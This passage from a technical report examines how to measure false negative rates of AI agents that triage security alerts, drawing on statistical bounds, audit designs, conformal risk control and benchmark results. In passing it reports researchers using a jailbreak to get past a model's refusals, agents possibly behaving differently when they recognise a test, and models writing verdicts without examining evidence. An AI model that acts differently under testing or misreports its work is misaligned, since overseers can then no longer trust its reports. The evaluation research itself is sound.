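Wilson's interval for one miss in five runs from 3.6% to 62%. For Agent B's ten misses in 100 it runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, close to the Clopper–Pearson interval of 4.9% to 17.6%. Wilson's interval is narrower because it contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average but less often for some rates, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% for every rate. The difference matters when misses are very rare. Under a one-sided 95% Wilson limit, 268 attacks without a miss are enough to show an FNR below 1%, but an agent with an FNR of 1% would pass that test 6.8% of the time, more than the intended 5%. Wilson's interval is fine for describing an agent, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for deciding whether to grant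 autonomy.

Showing that one agent is better than another takes far more data than showing that either meets a limit. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 cases per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Misses that nobody counts

These formulas need a correct count of misses, which a live SOC rarely has because nobody reviews most dismissed alerts. Agent B misses 10 of 100 attacks. If one of the ten later does visible damage and the other nine stay hidden, the records show 90 catches and one miss, which gives an FNR of 1.1% instead of the true 10%. Medical researchers face the same problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero side effects.

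The obvious remedy is to have analysts review a random sample of dismissals. One in 942 of Agent B's dismissals is a missed attack, so a sample of 500 contains none with probability

(1 − 1/942)^500 ≈ 59%

More often than not, the SOC would spend $10,000 on the audit and find no missed attacks. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in a sample of 500 shows only that fewer than about 0.6% of dismissals are attacks. There could still be 56 attacks among the 9,415 dismissals, and with 90 caught, the FNR could be as high as 38%. The SOC would have to audit about 2,800 dismissals for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 dismissals is an attack, it would have to review 29,956 dismissals and find no attacks, which would cost about $600,000.

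An audit works better if it samples more heavily where misses are more likely. In the earlier example, 9,000 of Agent B's dismissals were routine mail logins and 415, including all ten missed attacks, concerned changes to administrator accounts. If analysts review 200 of the 415 and 300 of the 9,000, the chance that they find no missed attack drops from 59% to about 0.1%.

Analysts must then correct for the uneven sampling. Each reviewed administrator alert stands for 415/200, or about 2.1, alerts, and each reviewed login for 30. If analysts find five attacks among the reviewed administrator alerts, they should estimate 5 × 2.1, or about ten, missed attacks. Without the weights, five attacks in 500 reviews would give an estimate of 94. The uneven audit gives a less precise estimate for logins than an even one would, because it reviews fewer of them, and 300 clean reviews are consistent with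 as many as about 90 attacks among 9,000 logins. Analysts should sample every class, since weighting cannot correct for misses in a class where nobody reviews any alerts.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Analysts also mislabel some attacks as harmless and some harmless alerts as attacks. A reviewer who recognises only half of the missed attacks halves the measured number of misses, so the SOC has to double its sample to establish the same limit. Mislabelling harmless alerts can distort the estimate more, because nearly all dismissed alerts are harmless. If a reviewer wrongly calls one harmless alert in 200 an attack, an audit of all Agent B's dismissals produces 47 false misses along with the ten real ones, and the FNR appears to be 39%. A second analyst can correct most of these errors with little extra work by rechecking only the 57 alerts that the first one flagged.

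Having two reviewers judge the same dismissals without seeing each other's verdicts also makes it possible to estimate how many attacks both overlooked. Ecologists count fish in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds eight attacks and the other six, with four in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's attacks, so a reasonable guess is that the second finds half of all attacks, which would make 12:

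estimated total = 8 × 6 / 4 = 12

The reviewers found ten attacks between them, so about two remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same attacks. If ten attacks are obvious and ten are too subtle for either reviewer to see, the two lists match and the formula gives a total of ten instead of twenty. A second AI agent is therefore a poor substitute for a second person if it runs on the same model as the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

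### Attacks with known answers

Testers can get a few hundred attacks with less effort by planting them. They carry out simulated attacks, or insert traces of such attacks into the logs, and count how many of the resulting alerts the agent dismisses. Because they already know which alerts are theirs, nobody has to search thousands of dismissals for a miss. Pan and colleagues describe deliberate error injection as a kind of accelerated testing, in which engineers concentrate on the conditions most likely to cause serious failures because random testing seldom produces them.

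Planted attacks may, however, be easier to catch than real ones. Testers tend to use familiar tools, some of which leave telltale names in the logs, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose 299 planted attacks without a miss establish an FNR below 1%, but the techniques that the testers used account for only 90% of real attacks. If the agent misses all the others, its true FNR could be 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test sets no limit on failures in real use unless there is some reason to think the test cases resemble the real ones. A partial check is to compare the agent's suspicion scores for planted attacks with its scores for real attacks that analysts have confirmed. If the planted attacks score much higher, the test was too easy.

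Testers can avoid artificial attacks by replaying the logs of confirmed incidents through the detection system, as Tsegai and colleagues did in their test. But these logs include only attacks that somebody noticed, which may also be the easiest for an agent to detect.

Testers can at least use the archive to estimate roughly how much it leaves out. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts upper bounds on the probability of a failure type that testers have not yet seen. It compared these bounds with the true probability in 1,000 simulated evaluations, using a collection of sessions whose failure types were all known. Such estimates depend partly on the number of types that have appeared exactly once, because many one-off types suggest that more are still to come. If 12 of 300 incidents each involved a technique found in no other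 incident, the chance that the next incident brings a new technique is roughly 12/300, or 4%. The estimate applies only to incidents drawn from the same stream as future ones, so it does not work for attacks that testers chose themselves.

Another drawback of published incidents is that the agent's model may have been trained on accounts of them. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from exercises on public training sites; solutions to the exercises were available online. They paraphrased the descriptions, removed company and user names, and gave the files neutral names, so that "steal.pcap" might become "capture.pcap". They also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, asking which address carried out a port scan reveals that one occurred, so they first asked whether the traffic showed any evidence of scanning.

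Rewording makes it harder for a model to recognise a case, but the logs still contain the same attack. Jajodia and colleagues therefore also tested models on cases published after the models' training data ended. An organisation's own unpublished incidents serve the same purpose, if it has enough of them.

### When 299 alerts are not 299 attacks

All the sample sizes above assume that alerts are independent, but often they aren't. An intruder scanning a web server may set off hundreds of nearly identical alerts, and an agent that misjudges one will probably misjudge the rest. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, all 225 attack alerts came from one campaign, and two detection rules produced 220 of them. A confidence interval calculated as if they were 225 separate attacks is much too narrow.

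Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (c − 1) × ρ

Here c is the average number of cases in a cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical outcomes. Kaur shows that even weak similarity greatly reduces the information the cases provide. With clusters of 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 299 alerts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. With ρ = 1, they provide only as much as 12. Kaur treats the correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final bound.

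Running an agent many times on one attack shows how consistently it handles that attack but gives little evidence about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that some of AI developers' published results count runs and others count tasks. One result from OpenAI concerned repeated runs of a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. The paper adds that a reported failure rate of 0% does not show that there were no failures unless the developer also gives the number of trials and how it rounded. For example, one failure in 300 trials is 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent.

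Testers therefore have to decide whether to measure the FNR per alert or per intrusion. If an intrusion sets off five alerts, an analyst may need to see only one of them. An agent that misses 10% of alerts, each independently of the others, would miss all five in one intrusion in 100,000. If its misses share a cause, such as a misunderstanding of one log format, it could miss one intrusion in ten. Counting intrusions avoids having to guess whether misses are independent, but few organisations have 299 intrusions to count.

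### Choosing a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

An organisation can also choose the error rate it wants and adjust the agent to meet it, rather than test an agent whose behaviour is fixed. Suppose the agent gives each alert a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and dismisses alerts that score below a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the agent misses fewer attacks but sends more alerts to analysts.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule for choosing it. The organisation first collects n known attacks that nobody used to build or tune the agent, and records their scores. It then tries cut-offs from low to high and keeps the highest one for which

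(missed attacks + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the FNR it will accept. The added 1 allows for the next attack, whose score nobody knows yet, by assuming the worst. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the n known attacks and the next one could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The next attack is then no more likely to be a miss than any of the others.

For α = 1%, the rule works with as few as 99 attacks, if the cut-off misses none of them. This is fewer than the earlier figure of 299 because the guarantee is weaker. The FNR is at most 1% on average over all the sets of 99 attacks that the organisation might have collected. The cut-off chosen from the one set it did collect has up to a 37% chance of missing more than 1% of attacks. With 299 attacks, the rule allows two misses, and that chance is about 42%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found similar variation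 when they set a program that outlines tumours in medical images to miss 10% of tumour pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

*Learn then Test*, by some of the same researchers, offers the stronger kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) proceed in three steps:

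1. List the candidate settings, and for each one start from the assumption that its error rate is too high.
2. Calculate from the known cases how likely so few errors would be if that assumption were true. This probability is the p-value.
3. Accept the settings whose p-values remain small enough after a correction for the number of settings tried.

With the usual 5% risk, the accepted settings all meet the limit with 95% confidence. The correction is necessary because a bad setting can look good by luck, and this becomes more likely as more settings are tried. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidate cut-offs, each needs a p-value of at most 0.25%, so a cut-off that misses no attacks must be tested on 597 attacks instead of 299. A better method for cut-offs is to test them in order from the most cautious to the riskiest and stop at the first one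 that fails the test. If the organisation fixes that order in advance, it needs no correction, and 299 attacks are enough.

The choice of which policies to test can determine whether a system gets a guarantee. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) applied risk control to alarms in intensive care, where silencing a real alarm is much like dismissing a real attack. It set a limit of silencing 5% of genuine alarms. Testing a fine grid of policies produced a certified policy in only 1 of 15 data splits. Using separate data to pick promising candidates first raised that to 8 of 15.

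*Learn then Test* also works when an error rate can both rise and fall as the setting changes. Precision is one example, because lowering the cut-off can add either real attacks or false alarms to the escalated cases. The 2022 rule can fail badly for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) has since extended the average guarantee to them.

### Guarantees for agents

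Researchers have begun to apply these methods to agents that act. *CORA* (2026) keeps the rate of harmful actions by an agent that operates a mobile phone below a limit the user sets. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate limit for each kind of field an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a recipient, an account or a credential. An overall limit can hide failures in rare but dangerous fields. The same reasoning supports testing each action class separately, which requires a few hundred cases per class.

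An agent can also meet a limit on wrong actions by acting on very few cases. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, had six language models name the technique behind each attack alert or hand the alert to an analyst. The limit applied to wrong attributions as a share of all attack alerts. At a limit of 5%, the models attributed 83% of alerts correctly on average. On one dataset, Gemma-2 met the limit with wrong attributions for 3.6% of alerts, but it decided only about 10% of alerts itself and got more than a third of those wrong. Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the agent must handle, and 16 of 18 combinations of model and dataset could meet the 5% limit while handling at least half of the alerts. The data contained only attacks, so the results don't measure how often the models would dismiss an attack as harmless.

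### Attackers who change their behaviour

Conformal guarantees hold for any model, however poor, but only while future attacks resemble the known ones closely enough to be exchangeable with them. An intruder can break this condition by imitating activity that the agent dismisses. New attacks then score lower while the cut-off stays the same, so the FNR rises above the limit.

A calibrated error rate can fail badly even when nobody optimises the attack. In *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), Li calibrated language models that assign network traffic to one of five classes. Each model returned a set of plausible classes that was meant to contain the right one 95% of the time. Li then randomly altered features that an attacker can control, such as the number and size of packets. After these changes, the sets contained the right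 class only 36–39% of the time on one dataset and 8–9% on another.

Calibrating on traffic with the same random changes brought coverage back to about 95%. On the first of those datasets, however, the average set contained more than four of the five classes, so an analyst still had to decide. Even with this calibration, coverage fell to 76–79% for one model and 87–88% for another when a stronger attacker could query the model's scores and pick the most damaging of 20 changes.

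Li instead gave the model only features that the attacker could not affect. None of 180 attack attempts then changed the model's input, so the guarantee still held, but accuracy on normal traffic fell by 7–14 percentage points. This approach may be hard to apply to an agent that reads log text, emails and chat messages, because an intruder can write some of that text.

The other option is to include adaptive attackers in the test, such as human testers, who can study the agent's verdicts and adjust their attacks. This evidence takes a lot of work to gather. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last response, has carried out only one trial. Under the zero-failure bound, showing that fewer than 5% of such campaigns succeed would take 59 independent campaigns without a success, and showing that fewer than 1% succeed would take 299.

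## Experiments on alert triage

An experiment can measure an agent's FNR only if it includes alerts from known attacks and lets the agent dismiss them. Few published experiments do both. The most detailed is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October 2026. Several earlier examples came from it. ALERT-BENCH gives an agent one alert at a time from four days of recorded activity, and the agent has to search the logs for evidence.

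### Five ways to organise one model

Tsegai and colleagues built five agents on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave them the same search tools. Each agent judged the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to attacks. The agents differed in how they organised the model's reasoning and how many searches they could make.

| Approach | How it works | Searches allowed | Attack alerts missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
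| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 15 | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

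Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best but still missed two in five attack alerts. Its accuracy was 92.6% because it wrongly escalated only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

The five agents often missed different alerts. At least one of them escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert that any of them flagged would have had an FNR of 11.6% and sent 27% of all alerts to analysts. If the misses had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine attack alerts. The actual number was almost three times that, which is unsurprising for agents that share a model. Even so, the combined result shows that the logs held enough evidence to catch most of the attacks that any single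 agent missed.

### Why the agents missed attacks

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found three patterns. The clearest was that the agents tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless, although it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. ReAct retrieved no records for 70 of the attack alerts and dismissed 69 of them (98.6%). It dismissed 30.3% of the attack alerts for which at least one search returned something.

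The habit of dismissing alerts for lack of evidence is hard to notice in a queue of mostly harmless alerts. Across the five agents, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones, so these dismissals were right 82% of the time. Searching for longer didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

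Empty searches correlate with missed attacks but may not cause them. Some attacks may leave few traces, which would make them harder both to find in the logs and to recognise. One comparison suggests that retrieval matters in its own right. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 attack alerts and escalated similar numbers of them, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall partly because it ended up with no records more often. But empty searches explain only part of the problem, since in 391 of the 602 misses the agent had found records and dismissed the alert anyway.

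Self-review was the second source of error. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. The two agents erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65 while it caught six fewer attack alerts, whereas Chain-of-Verification reversed correct escalations, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved nothing new, so it was reinterpreting evidence it had already seen.

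The agents searched about as often before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, with a difference of at most 25%. But four of the five agents made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This pattern overlaps with the problem of empty searches, since an agent that finds nothing is likely to dismiss the alert.

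### How AIDA works

To correct these faults, Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), the system that closed the alert about rebecca.blake's logins in the earlier example. A language model plays each of its three roles, and an alert goes through four steps:

1. The Strategist decides what to look for and can request up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and adds the results to a shared record that no role can overwrite. The record distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran properly and found nothing.
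2. The Strategist commits itself to a verdict, cites the entries that support it and states its confidence. If it has used up its searches, it must commit on the evidence it has.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the record, then points to evidence that contradicts the verdict or to missing evidence that could change it.
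4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides the case or orders another round of searches for something specific, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either a positive reason to consider the activity harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

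On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (an FNR of 3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other five agents, but almost none of that extra work was wasted, because 18.0% of the alerts were attacks and should have been escalated.

AIDA made 4.79 searches on average before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Ten of its investigations of attack alerts included an empty search, and four of its seven misses were among those ten. Each of the other agents had at least 97 such investigations. An AIDA investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with 1.6 cents for Direct-Prompt. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would therefore spend about $1,100 a day on AIDA, the cost of 55 human reviews at the $20 each assumed earlier.

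### Which part of AIDA lowered the FNR

Tsegai and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what each role contributed. They removed the roles in turn and reran the system on 300 of the alerts, including 54 from attacks.

| Version | Who decides | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
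| No Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| No Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Full AIDA | Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token.)

The debate between the roles made AIDA more precise but did not lower its FNR. The full system had the best F1 score, but it missed as many attack alerts as the Strategist working alone. The Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms from five to one. In the larger test, the Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 verdicts, all of them proposals to escalate harmless alerts. It never overturned a proposal to dismiss an attack alert, and with GPT-4.1 it never requested a second round of searches.

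The improvement in FNR must come from something the Strategist has and the earlier agents lacked. Working alone, the Strategist missed 7% of attack alerts in the ablation, while ReAct, which also chooses its searches one by one, missed 52% in the main test. The difference could come from the shared record or from the Strategist's instructions, which tell it to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try different searches when the first ones find nothing. They also include a warning that in reconnaissance, where an intruder probes a system for weaknesses, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. Every version in the ablation kept both the record and these instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the instructions account for most of the improvement, a SOC could get a similar FNR with less than a fifth of the tokens.

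The warning about reconnaissance also suits this test well, because nearly all of the test's attack alerts came from reconnaissance. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They excluded those alerts from the evaluation, but the instructions may still fit this network and intruder better than they would fit others.

Most of the differences in the table are too small to show which version is best. Only removing the Judge changed F1 by a statistically significant amount. The version without an Adversary missed the fewest attack alerts, but the difference comes from only two alerts. If that difference were real, this version would be the best choice, because a missed attack costs as much as 10,000 reviews.

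The choice of model made a larger difference than any role. Tsegai and colleagues ran the full system on the same 300 alerts with five open-weight models. The small Qwen3.5 9B exactly matched GPT-4.1 in both misses and false alarms. Gemma 4 31B missed none of the 54 attack alerts but raised 31 false alarms. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. An organisation that changes the model in such a system therefore has to measure the FNR again.

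### What an FNR of 3.1% covers

All 225 attack alerts came from one intrusion. Of these, 126 recorded directory enumeration, in which the intruder guesses web addresses to find hidden pages, and 94 recorded a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. AIDA missed only three of these 220. The other five alerts recorded scans for network services and attempts at privilege escalation, which gives an intruder administrator rights, and AIDA missed four of them. By the Clopper–Pearson method, four misses in five are consistent with an FNR anywhere from 28% to 99.5%, so the test gives only a very rough estimate of AIDA's FNR for these stages of an attack. Privilege escalation alerts are also usually more urgent than scanning alerts, because the intruder is already inside.

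Some of the misses may have been unavoidable given only the alert text. Three of the seven missed alerts were identical to log lines from harmless activity, except for the time and a process number.

A second scenario, with 337 alerts, gives some evidence about other attacks. Twenty of the alerts came from an intrusion that went on to password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of these and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in the logs, so it found nothing but the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge accepted the dismissal because neither can run its own searches. With one miss in 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Both scenarios also come from the same family of simulated networks.

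The base rate in the main test, 18%, is far higher than in most live queues. AIDA's precision there was 94.8%. If both of its error rates stayed the same and only 1% of alerts were attacks, precision would be

0.01 × 218/225 / (0.01 × 218/225 + 0.99 × 12/1,022) ≈ 45%

Out of 10,000 alerts, AIDA would then escalate about 213, of which 97 would be attacks. Its precision would be three times that of Agent B in the earlier examples, and analysts would not have to review 98% of the queue. It would also dismiss about three attacks, or one in every 3,100 alerts dismissed. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, the limit is one attack in every 10,000 dismissals, so AIDA would need an FNR below 1% before it could close alerts unattended.

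Error rates in actual use might well be higher, because three detection rules produced 96% of the harmless alerts in the main test, and a company with thousands of staff generates much more varied harmless activity. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

### Tests that supply the evidence

Other experiments have produced much better scores on easier versions of the task. In March 2026, Jajodia and colleagues published SIABench, the benchmark described earlier. Besides the training exercises, it contains 135 alerts for triage. For each alert, the agent receives a recording of about 10,000 network packets and must determine whether the alert is real.

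GPT-5 scored 97.1% on one set of 35 alerts. The set had only five attack alerts, and GPT-5 missed one of them, so its measured FNR was 20%, with the very wide interval calculated earlier for one miss in five. The other three models also caught exactly four of the five:

| Model | Accuracy | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
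| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 85.7% | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

Accuracy ranges from little better than a coin toss to nearly perfect, while the FNR is the same in every row.

The other 100 alerts are more informative because half of them are attacks. GPT-5 missed two of the 50 attacks and raised no false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed none and raised four false alarms. If the alerts are independent, zero misses in 50 attacks rules out an FNR above about 6%.

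These results look far better than the 40–70% that ordinary agents missed in ALERT-BENCH, probably in part because the models are newer, but the tasks also differ. In SIABench, the agent already has the recording that triggered the alert, so it can't miss the evidence by searching for the wrong thing. Nobody has run the same models on both tests, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a live SOC. Jajodia and colleagues also had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, because GPT-5 otherwise refused some of the benchmark's tasks. An organisation would have to decide what happens to alerts that its agent refuses to examine.

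Longer investigations were harder. SIABench includes 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as which computer the intruder used and what it downloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 did so in 5. Many failures followed from earlier ones, because an agent that couldn't extract a malicious file from the traffic couldn't answer later questions about that file.

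Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much retrieval matters. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of web server logs, once during an attack and once during normal activity. Four models judged each case 100 times. When given only a summary of the network alerts, no model called the attack malicious, and Gemma 3 27B called it harmless every time. When the models could choose from a list of prepared searches, they called it malicious in 81–100% of runs and harmless in at most 4%.

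That 4% is a share of runs on one attack, not a false negative rate. GPT-5-mini, the most cautious model, also saved the least work. It recognised the attack all 100 times but called the normal activity uncertain all 100 times, so it would have closed no cases if uncertain ones go to an analyst. Claude 3 Haiku never dismissed the attack and correctly dismissed the normal activity in 89 runs.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

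Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on alerts from working SOCs, which makes their data more realistic than data from a simulated network. CORTEX sends each alert to specialised agents and escalates it if any of them finds a reason to. Its F1 score on alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but give no figure for it. An F1 score of 0.78 is compatible with any FNR from 0% to 36%, depending on how many of the errors were false alarms.

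They also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they calculate it in an unusual way, on the alerts that the system judged to need no action. Taken literally, it is the share of dismissals that were wrong, which would mean that CORTEX wrongly dismissed one in every seven of those alerts. Their discussion instead treats the figure as a rate of false alarms, which would be much less worrying.

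The labels are human analysts' verdicts, so if an agent and the analysts both missed an attack, the agent's dismissal would count as correct. Some errors could come from the written rules that the agents follow. Under one rule, agents escalate malicious commands only if an administrator ran them. If an intruder ran malicious code from an ordinary account, an agent following this rule would not escalate it, even if it recognised the code.

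In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) test how well agents investigate attacks, but not how well they triage alerts. They simulated eight attacks on a fictional company's cloud systems and wrote questions that an agent answers by searching 57 tables of logs. A correct answer scores 1 point. A wrong answer that contains an intermediate clue gets partial credit, with 0.4 for the last step before the answer and less for earlier ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606. Every question assumes that an attack took place, so the agent never has to decide whether to close an alert.

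*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions about malware and about reports on attackers. An answer counts only if the model picks every correct option and no others. Models got 23–34% of the malware questions right, and those that could read images got 43–53% of the questions on reports. These scores measure how well a model understands security material it is given. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious insiders, responds to this limitation by having agents work through 51 days of raw records without a list of possible answers.

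*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) does report recall, and its results show that the two error rates can differ widely. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, had an accuracy of 67% but caught fewer than a quarter of the critical threats. Qwen3-Next-80B caught 95.8% of them, close to AIDA's recall, but also flagged 77.6% of the harmless cases. At a base rate of 1%, only 1.2% of the cases it flagged would be real threats, so its flags would be almost useless to an analyst.

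Agents do worst when they have no alert to start from. Security Today (2026) reported on a benchmark from the security company Simbian, in which agents search logs for malicious events without being told how many there are. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 2% of the events, often because they treated the search as finished too early. Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as many as Gemini 3 Flash, at roughly 100 times the cost.

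| Source | The agent's task | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | Search logs, then dismiss or escalate an alert | Reported: 3.1–70.2% with GPT-4.1 |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Judge an alert from a supplied traffic recording | 0–20%, from their counts |
| *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* | Pick out critical threats in security data | 4% to over 75%, from recall |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | Judge one attack 100 times | 0–4% of runs called it harmless |
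| Wei and colleagues | Dismiss or escalate alerts from working SOCs | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer questions about known attacks | Not applicable |
| Deason and colleagues | Answer multiple-choice questions | Not applicable |
| Security Today on Simbian | Hunt for malicious events without an alert | About 98% of events for two models |

### Newer models

The triage experiments used models well behind the ones that organisations can now buy. Most of the ALERT-BENCH results come from GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. It scored 0.338 on Wu and colleagues' investigation questions, little more than half the score of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out seven months later. Models that investigate better should miss fewer attacks, particularly if they search more skilfully, but no triage experiment with a published FNR appears to have used a model from the second half of 2026.

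The best measured results so far are AIDA's seven misses in 225 related alerts and Claude Sonnet 4.5's zero misses in 50 alerts with the evidence supplied. Neither result shows a false negative rate (FNR) below 1%, which would take 299 independent attacks without a miss. Current models may already achieve that rate, but an organisation would have to establish this with its own tests.

Recent tests by vendors suggest that buying the strongest model does not guarantee reliable triage. Cisco Talos, a security research group, compared 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort on security operations center (SOC) work and found that more effort sometimes lowered the score. Some combinations that typically scored well occasionally did poorly. Elastic, which sells security software, checks whether its agent ran a search and read the result, because a model can write a convincing verdict without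 looking at any evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most recent model with both error rates on record, from a test by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The task was to decide whether code contained a flaw, so the figures don't transfer directly to alerts. With a plain prompt, the model missed 0.9% of the flaws but flagged 92.5% of the safe code. With a different prompting strategy, it flagged only 58.6% of the safe code but missed 23.1% of the flaws. AWS considers 10% the highest acceptable value for either rate, and none of the 12 models it tested met both limits.

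## Experiments on malware verdicts, software fixes and incident response

A triage agent gives one verdict per alert, which a tester can mark right or wrong. An agent that analyses a suspicious file, repairs a program or cleans up after an intruder produces a longer result, which can be partly right and partly wrong or incomplete. The best evidence on this problem comes from software fixes, because a tester can run the repaired program and attack it again.

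### Malware verdicts

Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft described in August 2025, assesses whether a file is malicious without information about the file's origin. It uses decompilers, which turn a compiled program back into something like source code, and analyzes the file function by function. It then writes a report with its verdict and the supporting evidence.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests. One used Windows drivers, the programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public collection and the harmless ones from Windows Update. The other, harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated tools could classify and that were waiting for expert review.

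| Measure | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| FNR | 17% | 74% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |
| Malware among the files it did not flag | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 2 |

The last row follows from the others. A precision of 89% with these error rates implies that about 55% of the hard files were malware. Out of 4,000 files, that is about 2,200 malicious ones, of which the agent flagged 580 and missed 1,640. It also left about 1,710 harmless files unflagged. A hard file that the agent did not flag therefore had a 51% chance of being harmless, only slightly higher than the 45% chance before the analysis.

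Such an agent can be useful for blocking files but not for clearing them. If it blocked every hard file it flagged, it would stop about 580 malicious files before an expert looked at them. It would also block about 70 harmless files, which an administrator could release. An expert would still need to check the unflagged files.

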